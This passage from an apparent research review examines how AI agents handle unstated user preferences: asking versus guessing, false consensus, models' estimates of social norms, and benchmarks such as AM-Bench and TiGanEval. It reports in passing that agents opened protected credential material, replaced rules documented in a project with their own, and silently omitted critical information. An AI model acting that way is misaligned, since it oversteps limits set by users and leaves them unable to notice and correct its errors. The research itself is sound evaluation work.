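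In simulations, this robot avoided lava that the literal robot drove into. The same reasoning would have saved the sourdough starter, since the man's silence about it was not evidence that he wanted it thrown away. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect robots will need to ask follow-up questions.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether a robot should assume that people act in order to teach it. In their example, a robot that knows it may use the pavement, but is unsure about the grass, sees a person take the pavement. If the person is just getting somewhere, and would choose at random if both were allowed, a robot that started with a 50% chance that the grass is allowed should lower it to one third. If the person is teaching, they would have walked on the grass if it were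 allowed, to show the robot that it was, so the robot can conclude that it isn't.

Either assumption can be wrong, but they prove that wrongly assuming a teacher is never the better mistake. The proof ranks four pairs from best to worst:

1. a person who teaches, and a robot that expects teaching
2. a person who teaches, and a robot that doesn't expect it
3. a person who doesn't teach, and a robot that doesn't expect it
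4. a person who doesn't teach, and a robot that expects teaching

The first pair does at least as well as the second because its robot responds to a teacher in the best possible way. The second does at least as well as the third because a teacher, by definition, helps that robot at least as much as someone who isn't teaching. The third does at least as well as the fourth because its robot again responds to the actual person in the best possible way.

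Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who moved through a simple grid, some for points and some also to teach another person which tiles were safe. Even from people trying to teach, a robot that didn't expect teaching inferred the safe tiles slightly more accurately than one that did, though this difference could be chance. Only 70% of the people trying to teach fit the model of a teacher better than the model of someone not teaching. They were giving demonstrations rather than instructions, but if the result extends to silence, an agent that isn't sure whether someone left something out on purpose should treat the omission as weak evidence.

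### When to guess, ask or show

Whether a 5% or 16% chance of error is acceptable depends on the costs. Suppose a wrong guess costs the person 10 and a question costs them 1. When most B-holders speak up, guessing A has an expected loss of 0.53, so the robot should guess. When false consensus keeps most of them quiet, guessing has an expected loss of 1.63, so the robot should ask. In general, it should ask when

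chance that the guess is wrong > cost of asking / cost of a wrong guess

The ratio here is 10%, and the chance of B exceeds 10% once more than 40% of B-holders stay silent. Wrongly assuming that most B-holders speak up is the slightly worse mistake here, because the robot then guesses and loses 0.63 more than if it had asked. If it wrongly assumes that most of them stay silent, it asks and loses 0.47 more than if it had guessed.

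Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a language model agent that follows a general version of this rule. It estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the largest net gain, or acts if no question has one. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, it did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the agent's confidence fell below a fixed threshold. That method ignores the stakes, since a 5% risk of error is acceptable for a toaster but not for a sourdough starter that the owner has kept alive for ten years.

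The rule assumes that people answer correctly, but they may not if they have no settled preference or want to seem easy to please. *CAPTURE* (2026) adds the expected loss from a wrong answer to the loss from asking. If 10% of answers about the toaster are wrong, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, so the robot should guess even in the second case.

The robot's third option is to take a small, reversible step and show it to the person. It could leave the toaster out and send a photo with the note "I left this here, tell me if you'd like it put away". Suppose the inconvenience to the person is 0.2 for reading the note and 2 for objecting and waiting for the robot to fix it.

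| What the robot does | Expected loss if 20% of B-holders stay silent | Expected loss if 70% stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the toaster out without saying so | 0.53 | 1.63 |
| Asks first | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leaves it out and shows the person | 0.31 | 0.53 |

Showing is the best option in both cases, but only if people look at the photo and say what they think. In the second case, asking is better if more than 36% of B-holders would miss the note or be too polite to object. Showing also can't replace asking before an irreversible step, like throwing out the starter.

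Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give their agent this option by counting a possible correction as part of the value of acting. They tested it on ambiguous questions, with another language model playing the user. When the user could correct a wrong answer, the agent asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods they compared. However, the agent looks only one step ahead, and they have not yet tested it with real users.

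A building game can test whether an agent follows the asking rule. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had language models build block structures for two speakers, who each left out a colour or number in 12 of 20 instructions. The obvious guess was to repeat the colour or number just used, which was always right for one speaker but wrong 8 times out of 12 for the other. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question lost 5. A wrong structure therefore scored 20 points less than a correct one, so asking was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 25%. A builder who knew both speakers would never question the first and would ask about every gap left by the second.

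None of the three 2025 models came close to this. One hardly asked, and the other two asked both speakers about equally often. In a version for people, nobody answered the participants' questions, but those who asked at all still did so in 37% of trials with the unreliable speaker and 28% with the reliable one.

### When people ask for something they don't prefer

An agent can misread requests as well as silence. Some people who like having the toaster out might ask a helper to put it away because they think everyone else expects a bare worktop. Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer the toaster out and 20 prefer it put away. If 30% of the first group and 80% of the second ask for it to be put away, that makes 24 requests from the first group and 16 from the second, so 60% of the requests come from people who prefer it out.

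An agent that tried only to match private preferences would leave the toaster out after being told to put it away, but there is a strong case for following the request. A man may like the toaster on the worktop in general and still want it in the cupboard when his parents visit, and his request already reflects that. The 60% also depends heavily on the share of A-holders who ask for B, which nobody has measured. If only 5% did, the figure would be 20%. If agents overruled such requests, the 16 people who really want B would have no way of getting it, because they have already asked for it as plainly as they can.

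Asking "are you sure?" may not help, since someone who asked for a bare worktop in order to seem respectable will probably say yes. The agent could instead mention that most people leave their toasters out, if it has good evidence for this, and let the person decide. In Riyadh, men who learned what other men thought about women working outside the home became more willing to sign their wives up for a job service. But the same remark could put pressure on someone who really wants a bare worktop, so it makes sense only when following the request would have serious drawbacks.

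An agent can also avoid overruling people by showing them alternatives, as Wilde and colleagues did with their factory robot. This most helped the people whose traffic rules had slowed the robot the most, and different people's rules became more alike.

The agent has more reason to speak up when a request rests on a factual mistake. *BASIS* (2026) tests language models on requests that would make sense if the user's belief were true, but are useless or harmful because it is false. In an example from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of these payments went through the first time, so following the request would charge customers twice.

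Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should meet a task's true requirements even when the user doesn't know all of them. This is convincing for the payments, because the owner surely doesn't want to charge anyone twice and the agent can check the records to see what happened. But the agent can't find anything in the kitchen to prove that the man is wrong about where he wants his toaster.

### Which questions to ask first

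Questions are most valuable on points where people disagree but expect agreement. The disagreement makes a guess risky, and people who expect agreement don't think to mention what they want. The share of requests in which an agent guesses wrongly after silence is the minority's share of the population times the fraction of the minority who stay silent. The table gives invented figures for four kinds of point.

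| Kind of point | Minority's share | Minority's silence rate | Requests with a wrong guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People disagree but expect agreement | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| People disagree and know it | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Nearly all agree, and the few others think they are typical | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Nearly all agree, and the few others know they are unusual | 5% | 20% | 1% |

Multiplying the last column by the harm a wrong guess would do shows where asking would help most. A researcher can find points of the first kind by asking people what they want and what percentage of others they think want the same, then looking for points on which both camps give high estimates. The term-paper story at Stanford was such a point, because each camp on average thought it was the majority. An agent without such data needs another source for these estimates, such as a language model's estimate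 of how common each preference is.

When people agree but don't realise it, the agent often doesn't need to ask. If most people want their cupboards left alone but are too embarrassed to say so, an agent that leaves cupboards alone by default will satisfy them without making anyone admit to being fussy.

A question is also worthless if every likely answer leads to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether agents find the few facts that would change their decision. It uses planning problems in which a program can calculate exactly how much each missing fact matters. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), a language model chooses questions by estimating how a user might respond and how each response would change its beliefs.

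A few well-chosen questions can work better than many. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their agent on cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. For new users, it satisfied 56% of the preferences, about six points more than an agent that always asked. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. However, the agent reached 56% only when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without them it satisfied 49.5%, so some of its success came from information about what people tend to want.

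Agents may also fail to notice that they need to ask. An agent usually notices a missing goal because it can't finish the work without it, but it can finish without noticing a missing prohibition. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) estimates that answering the questions agents now ask would let them complete much of their unfinished work but wouldn't prevent most constraint violations. It recommends asking before any action that depends on the missing information.

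The timing and grouping of questions also affect how disruptive they are. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that people need time to recover from a badly timed interruption. Suppose each interruption causes a loss of 0.8, plus 0.2 for each question asked. If not asking about a point has an expected loss of 0.7, asking about it separately isn't justified, because that causes a loss of 1. Asking about three such points together causes a loss of 1.4 but avoids an expected loss of 2.1.

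### Drawing out what people haven't said

The easiest evidence to get may be in the surroundings. An empty, toaster-sized space in a cupboard full of crumbs is a good sign that the toaster belongs there. Liu and colleagues examined 100 conversations between people and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. The agent could have looked at the project and inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. Looking before asking also helps when users don't know the answer, as with the payments that had already gone through.

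If the surroundings don't settle the matter, the agent can interview the person. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) had language models ask users open-ended questions, then tested how well the models could predict those users' decisions. These interviews could overcome many problems with written prompts and labelled examples, such as requiring users to foresee unusual cases. But the interviewer also has to think of the right topic to ask about.

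People can choose between contrasting examples without having to describe what they want. A man who couldn't say where his fruit bowl belongs may know immediately which of two photos of his kitchen he prefers. His choice doesn't show why he prefers it, though, especially if the photos differ in several ways. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) has people also say which features matter to them when they compare examples. Its method treats what they choose to mention as a clue to what they care about, and can learn from fewer examples as a result.

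All these methods take effort, and *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* notes that reflecting on one's own goals and preferences is mentally demanding. The up to 20 choices that Wilde and colleagues asked for may be reasonable for a robot that will drive around a factory every day, but would be far too many for tidying one kitchen once. Repeated work justifies more questions. If the robot will tidy the same kitchen ten times and the person would never correct it, even the 5% chance of B adds up to an expected loss of 5.3, compared with a loss of 1 for asking one question.

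An agent can learn from past behaviour and corrections without extra effort from the user. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) studies household agents that infer a person's preferences from a few earlier actions and apply them in new scenes. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, earlier choices guided the AI slightly better than people's written instructions did. But a correction usually concerns one result and doesn't state the rule behind it. "The toaster was still out" could mean that the man wants every appliance put away, or that he wanted the toaster put away only because his parents were coming.

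Agents often fail to infer the general rule behind a reported problem. In Liu and colleagues' simulated projects, users reported the consequences of a missed requirement, such as a customer being charged twice. The eight strongest models fixed 45% of the reported problems in their next attempt and another 15% in the one after. They left the other 40% unfixed, although they usually met those requirements when the instruction included them. The most common failure was fixing the reported case but missing the general rule.

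Applying a rule too widely can be just as harmful. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what happens when an AI assistant stores a user's preference for short answers. Some models left out critical information, whether the user had stated the preference or the model had inferred it. At least three quarters of these omissions came with no warning, so the user had no way of knowing there was anything to correct.

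## Whose common sense a language model supplies

An agent that has to guess about the toaster needs an estimate of what people want, and a language model can supply one for almost any household question. Nguyen and colleagues tested such estimates by comparing 35 models with the 2,046 Americans who had rated Whiting and Watts's 4,407 claims. Most models did worse than a typical person.

### Thirty-five models and 4,407 claims

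The team first treated each model as a survey respondent. In separate chats, they asked it whether it agreed with a claim and whether most people would, then scored its answers against the human majority, as they did for people. The models averaged 71.9%, and 25 of the 35 scored below the human median of 79.4%. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the people.

These models are old. All but one came out between October 2022 and June 2024, according to the appendix by Nguyen and colleagues. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, scored 75.7%, lower than a GPT-4 version from April 2024 (80.6%). But GPT-5 normally reasons before it answers, and the prompt discouraged this by asking for only a yes or no. Nobody seems to have run the test on a newer model.

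The overall score also combines two abilities, agreeing with the majority and predicting what it thinks, and an agent filling a gap mainly needs the second. GPT-5's own opinion matched the majority on 71.9% of claims, but it correctly predicted the majority opinion on 79.6%. Every GPT-4 and Claude model in the study was also better at predicting the majority than at agreeing with it. A developer would therefore do better to ask such a model how most people want a tidy kitchen to look than to ask for its own opinion.

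Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as an imaginary population, counting a 95% probability of answering yes as 95% of its members agreeing. GPT-3.5 had a 95% probability of agreeing that "Experience is imperative to run a country", but only a 40% probability of saying that most people would agree. The claim therefore scores √(0.90 × 0.40), or 60%, in the imaginary population, compared with 83% among real people.

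Across all the claims, the best model's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.43, and GPT-4o's at 0.13. Nguyen and colleagues compare these figures with the correlation of 0.60 between two halves of the human sample, a lenient standard because the halves were so small. The full sample's reliability is about 0.75, so a model whose scores exactly matched the population's would correlate with the human scores at about √0.75, or 0.87.

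Part of the problem is that most models' probabilities are close to 0 or 1, probably because their training rewards a single best answer. If a model answers yes 99% of the time both to a claim that 70% of people accept and to one that 95% accept, its answers on this test don't distinguish the two claims. It might still give the right percentages if asked for them. An agent therefore shouldn't treat a model's confidence as the share of people who agree.

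Ordinary common-sense benchmarks, which have an answer key, are not a good substitute. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether 23 models' scores on four such benchmarks predicted their performance on eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. After accounting for general ability, the benchmark scores improved predictions most for a task about characters' false beliefs and one about physically plausible stories. They improved predictions on only some measures of recognising indirect requests, which is closer to what a household agent does.

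### Asking newer models for an average

Newer models do well when asked to estimate an average. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares models' predictions with ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate 37 behaviours are in 15 situations, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions were off from the average ratings by 0.68 points, closer than any participant's own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 96% of participants.

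The comparison is unfair to the participants, though, because they gave their own opinions rather than predicting the average. Someone who thinks it is fine to sing on a bus, but knows that most people disagree, would count as inaccurate. The study shows that these models can estimate American norms fairly well, but not that they can do so better than Americans can.

The models also made similar mistakes. Participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, perhaps because they thought of hymn books and scripture. GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73, and Claude's and Gemini's predictions were also too low. The correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so an agent that checks one model's guess against another's learns less than it would if their errors were independent.

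Models are much worse at estimating how norms differ between countries. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones. For a typical scenario, the estimates correlated with the survey results across societies at 0.23 to 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour like talking or reading a newspaper. Prompting in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

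When the prompt named no society, the answers resembled each model's estimates for the United States. However, depending on the model, survey results from between 3 and 23 other societies were closer to these answers than the American results were. An agent that asks a model what "most people" want may therefore get a rough estimate of what Americans want, even if its user lives in Algiers.

An agent also needs second-order beliefs to find the points on which people disagree but expect agreement. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had models predict what people in 125 countries had guessed about their compatriots' willingness to give 1% of their income. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average. Its error fell to 5.4 points when the prompt included the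 share who were actually willing. With the same information, Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose slightly, from 13.0 to 14.9 points, because it relied too heavily on the true share. All the models were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on household preferences.

### False consensus in language models

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave the four Stanford stories to four models that are now well out of date. Each model played 40 students who differed in name, gender and nationality. When the models could choose freely, they often gave the same answer for every student (all 40 of GPT-4's students chose to write the term paper alone), so there were no opposing groups to compare. Choi and colleagues therefore told the model which option its student had chosen, then asked what percentage of people would agree.

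The table shows how many points higher the estimate for an option was when the student had supposedly chosen it.

| Story | People in 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term paper | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Supermarket | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Speeding ticket | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Space programme | 8.9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |
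| Average | 17.2 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

(Choi and colleagues give the human gap for the space story as 17.2, but that is the average of all four stories.)

Since the experimenters assigned the choices, the gaps show that a choice mentioned in the prompt can change a model's estimate of what other people would do, not that the model projects its own preferences. A model that knows a lot about students should hardly change its estimate after learning what one student chose. Mixtral's gap of 40.5 points in the supermarket story is larger than the 33 that would be reasonable for someone who knew only that one choice. An agent might make the same mistake after hearing a man call his toaster rule normal, so it would be safer to ask the model how common the rule is in a separate chat that doesn't mention him.

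Changing the prompt gave mixed results. In the supermarket story, adding an argument for the opposite choice changed Claude's gap from 25.5 to −29.5, reversing the bias. Having the model write out its reasoning and then reconsider it cut Claude's gap to 2.3 but raised GPT-4's from 8.3 to 24.5. Choi and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning can reduce the effect, but neither change was a dependable remedy in these results.

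No one seems to have repeated this work with recent models. Later studies report that models make a different error, overstating how much people agree. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within a subgroup. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed more than the real groups they were imitating. On a version of the task with no familiar answer to recall, the simulated groups agreed almost completely and were mostly wrong.

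Neither study measured the false consensus effect, because neither compared estimates from opposing camps. But overstated agreement could do an agent more harm. Suppose 70% of people want the toaster left out, and the model estimates 95%. An agent that asks whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10% should ask here, because that chance is 30%, but it will guess because it estimates the chance at 5%.

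### When most people misjudge the people affected

People also make mistakes when they fill gaps on behalf of others. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked participants about AI systems that would decide welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more of them. Participants rated their preference for each combination of speed and accuracy from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others tried to answer as the other group would, with claimants answering as non-claimants and vice versa.

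In a representative sample of 987 Americans, claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing to accept the AI than non-claimants. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, so they predicted roughly their own group's answers. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, so they also allowed for very little of the difference.

The second study had 1,462 British participants, about half of whom received the benefit Universal Credit. This time, participants earned £0.03 for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Non-claimants who knew claimants, or had claimed other benefits themselves, were not clearly more accurate.

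Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The British results support this more clearly than the American ones, in which both groups were wrong by similar amounts and only about 95 claimants made predictions. An earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), called the error false consensus. But participants didn't estimate their own group's answers, so the studies can't show the false consensus effect as Ross and colleagues measured it, and the non-claimants' predictions look more like self-projection.

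These figures show that a majority default can differ from what the people it affects want. If a government set its policy by the average preference in the American sample, which had about four non-claimants for every claimant, the policy would be 4.7 points too high for claimants but only 1.2 points too low for non-claimants. Asking claimants would be the most accurate way to find out what they want. Letting non-claimants speak for them would be even less accurate than using the average, with an error of 6.4 points.

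But differences of this size are of little use in predicting any one person's answer. When the AI and the public servants performed equally well, the British answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points. If answers vary that much within each group, a randomly chosen claimant would be less willing than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56% of the time. Both studies also date from 2022, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

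### Majority, group or individual

Assuming that a new user shares the majority's preference gives the fewest wrong guesses and requires no personal data. But the errors always fall on people with unusual preferences, and this approach ignores how much each error matters. The default should minimise total harm, even if most people would have chosen differently. Suppose 95 out of 100 households slightly prefer a scented cleaning spray, and in the other five it sets off somebody's asthma. If going without the scent counts as a harm of 1 and an asthma attack as a harm of 50, using the scented spray everywhere causes a total harm of 250, while using an unscented one causes 95.

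An agent can instead follow the majority in the user's own group. This helps when groups differ a lot, as the regions of India do over food. Suppose 90% of one group want the toaster left out, but only 40% of another group of the same size do. A single default of leaving it out would be wrong for 35% of people, and separate defaults would be wrong for 25%. However, the 40% of the second group who want the toaster out would now get the wrong default because most of their group prefers otherwise. If the shares were 90% and 60%, both groups would get the same default, so the agent would have no reason to find out which group a user belonged to.

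Language models make the stereotyping worse if they exaggerate how uniform each group is. An agent may also guess a user's group wrongly from a name or accent, and many people would not want a household robot to work out their religion or whether they claim benefits. A group default is much easier to justify when users mention the group themselves, for example by saying they keep a kosher kitchen.

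The user's own history is usually the best guide once there is enough of it. Let *p* be the share of people who want the toaster put away, and *k* the number of times this user has put it away on *n* occasions. Let *m* be the number of occasions that the general figure should count for. A reasonable estimate of the chance that the user wants it put away is

(*mp* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*)

With *p* at 20% and *m* at 1, seeing the man put his toaster away once raises the estimate to 60%. With *m* at 5, the robot would have to see it four times before the estimate passed 50%. A low *m* suits stable habits, such as where someone keeps the toaster, and a high *m* suits choices that vary from day to day. The formula lets an agent start with the majority's preference and gradually replace it with the user's.

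A history has drawbacks too. It records somebody's home life in detail, so users should be able to see and delete it. It can mislead the agent if it includes the agent's own guesses. If the robot leaves the toaster out and the man says nothing, counting this as his choice would make the robot more confident without good reason.

Stored preferences can also affect unrelated answers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that favoured a user's existing opinion when asked for an evaluation, sometimes without mentioning that opinion. A robot with a record of the man's dislike of clutter should clear his worktop, but still give him a balanced answer if he asks whether a coffee machine is worth buying.

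The person giving the instruction may not be the one who lives with the result. The agent can learn from the man's history that he likes a bare worktop, but not that his flatmate makes toast at six every morning. In a welfare office, an official would give the instruction, but a wrong rejection would harm the claimants. In such cases, the agent needs evidence from the people affected, because the person instructing it may be no better at guessing their preferences than the non-claimants were.

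## How to test whether agents meet unstated expectations

To test an agent on unstated expectations, researchers give it an instruction with a requirement missing and check whether the result meets that requirement anyway. What a failure means depends on why the requirement is missing. People leave things out for many reasons, but three are enough to sort the existing tests:

- The user holds a preference and thinks it too obvious to mention. An agent can meet it by knowing what people want, provided that people really do want it.
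- A rule applies, but nobody mentioned it. An agent can follow it only if the situation gives some sign of it.
- The user doesn't know about the requirement. An agent has to discover it from the task itself.

Only the first kind of test could show how well agents handle false consensus. Four tests from 2025 and 2026 together cover all three causes. In each, researchers rather than users decided which unstated requirements counted.

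### Expectations that seem too obvious to mention

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one each, to listen to a podcast. Besides connecting them, the agent must switch on mono audio, so that each earbud plays the whole sound, and centre the balance, which leans far to the right. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent must also restart it. The user doesn't mention the settings or the restart, and the agent can't ask the user anything, but it can find the settings by looking.

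An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement. The best of the 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, although on average it met 72.7% of a scenario's requirements. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts and found that agents often acted without first checking the calendar or current settings. Others switched on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on. All 16 models are old by now, so these scores are weak evidence about current agents.

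This test is the closest to the toaster example, because its scenarios assume a user who has an expectation and thinks it goes without saying. But its scores don't distinguish between two kinds of failure. A model may not think of mono audio, or it may think of it and make a mistake while changing the settings. To tell these apart, researchers need to run the same task with the requirement stated.

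Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, made that comparison for travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of computer code. They compiled 20 requirements for each and put ten at a time into the prompt. For someone planning a week in China in July, the unstated requirements could include mentioning visas and warning about the weather.

The models GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 reliably met 41.1% of the requirements that the prompt left out, where "reliably" means in at least 98% of their answers. Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of answers that met it by only 22.6 percentage points on average.

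The models did much better on format, reliably meeting 70.7% of unstated requirements such as avoiding special characters, though only five of the 60 requirements concerned format. They did worst on conditional rules, such as including a visa reminder for trips abroad, at 22.9%. Even that figure may be too high, because the checking program counted a conditional rule as met whenever it didn't apply. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the overall figure was 25.1%.

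People who test an agent by reading a few of its answers can also easily miss rules that apply only to some requests. Suppose a rule applies to 20% of requests and the model breaks it half the time, so one answer in ten contains a violation. The chance of seeing at least one violation in *n* answers is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which first exceeds 95% at *n* = 29. Yang and colleagues point out that this assumes the reader recognises every violation.

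Stating every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem for these models. They followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but when a prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o followed only 85.0% of them. Developers therefore have some reason to leave out requirements that a model already meets without being told. They then have to retest the model after each update, because one new version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

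A developer who leaves out the visa reminder may think it obvious, may never have thought of it, or may not want it, so the 41.1% can't be attributed to any one of these reasons.

### Rules that nobody mentioned

For AM-Bench, published in October 2026, Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 office and computing tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were deliberately made vague or left out. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input), for a total of 20,160 runs.

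| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Stating constraints vaguely or leaving them out lowered completion by an average of 2.1 points and compliance by an average of 73.0 points. Someone who checked only whether the agents finished the work would hardly have noticed a difference.

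The agents seldom asked about the constraints. They asked for some kind of clarification in 5.8% of runs with vague constraints and 4.9% with missing ones, compared with 31.8% when the goal was missing. The rate also varied by harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs, while the averages for the other three were between 8.5% and 10.7%. A score for "asking when unsure" therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

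An example task suggests that the 73-point drop is weaker evidence that agents lack common sense than it looks. The agent has to find three possible times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The complete version includes a ban on opening protected profiles or a "validation packet", and a warning in the packet's description that it contains protected credentials. The version with missing constraints omits both the ban and the warning, and includes an instruction to use any validation material that seems useful. Opening the packet still counts as a violation.

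A careful human assistant would probably have opened the packet too. Such a case shows that an agent can break a rule without any sign of trouble, but not that the agent ignored something everyone knows. The version with vague constraints is somewhat fairer because it still forbids clearly secret material, but even there the new description presents the packet as something the agent needs to complete its submission.

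### Requirements the user doesn't know about

The payment example, in which a shop owner asks for a module that would charge customers twice, comes from TiGanEval, a test by Liu and colleagues that was also published in October 2026. It has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none.

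In another of these tasks, Marek wants a program that checks every night whether his company's computer services still have their intended settings. He asks for a list of new problems each morning. He doesn't say that a problem lasting several nights should keep a single entry, because he hasn't thought about how the program will store its entries. The agent can work out this requirement from recordings of earlier runs.

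If the first attempt does not meet every requirement, a language model playing Marek reports something he has noticed, such as several entries for the same problem. GPT-5.6-Luna met one of the five requirements at first and all five after three such reports. GPT-5.6-Sol met two at first and never met more.

When the instruction spelled out all five requirements, the eight strongest models met all of them on the first attempt in 61% to 83% of tasks. With the partial instruction, they did so in 3% to 28%. Each model's success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, even though the system prompt included a warning that the owner's messages might be incomplete or wrong about causes. The share of individual requirements they met fell less, by 23 to 43 percentage points, because missing one requirement is enough to fail a task.

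Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by all twelve models they tested. In 25, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, the agent ran a check that showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it.

None of this measures how agents deal with false consensus. Marek can't overestimate how many people share a requirement he has never thought of. A survey of other people's preferences wouldn't help the agent either, because the answer is in the project's records. An agent could meet every requirement in TiGanEval by investigating thoroughly and still put the toaster in the wrong place in a kitchen with no clues about where it goes.

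The same team studied 100 real conversations and found that 56% of first instructions were incomplete, but this result is less specific about the cause. Some users may not have formed the missing requirement yet, and others may have thought it obvious. The finding that agents could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements also needs some caution. The annotators knew what the user later asked for, and the curse of knowledge could have made it look more predictable than it was. They also counted errors that appeared during the work as available evidence, so an agent couldn't have inferred all of these requirements at the start.

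### Who decided that the expectation was shared

| Test | Why the requirement is missing | Who decided that it counts | What happens if the agent asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | The user supposedly finds it obvious | An author and two experts, unanimously | It has no way to ask |
| Yang and colleagues | The prompt leaves it out, for any reason | One of three annotators, or the writer of an existing prompt | Nobody answers |
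| Huang and colleagues | The researchers blurred or removed it | The researchers | Nobody answers |
| Liu and colleagues | The user doesn't know about it | A language model, then human reviewers | A simulated user says what they know |

TiGanEval relies least on popular agreement. Its designers told the planning model to include only requirements necessary "for any reasonable owner", and human reviewers checked that evidence in the project determined the right behaviour.

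There is no such evidence for travel advice. Yang and colleagues recruited three annotators per task from their contacts and asked each to pick up to ten important requirements from a list. They kept any requirement that at least one annotator picked, and kept the 21 from existing prompts without a vote. If only 20% of people think a requirement is important, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of three randomly chosen people does. The chance that all three do is under 1%.

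They kept this variety deliberately because developers have different priorities. As a result, a model can miss one of their requirements without lacking common sense. For example, one travel requirement calls for a section on the safety of travelling alone and, as worded, applies even to a family holiday.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter set a stricter standard. An author revised each scenario, two experts checked it, and all three had to agree. The experts looked for expectations peculiar to the author. However, they reviewed a draft that already contained the answer, and a requirement like mono audio seems obvious once someone has pointed it out. Reviewers can also find an expectation reasonable without knowing how many people share it.

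The instructions for the language model that drafted the scenarios show how doubtful an "obvious" expectation can be. One example is that someone who says "Turn on Low Power Mode" may want this only if the battery is low, though surely many people who say it just want it on. Another is that an agent should remove location data before sharing party photos publicly, which some people would want and others have never considered. Both were meant to inspire the model and may not have become scenarios.

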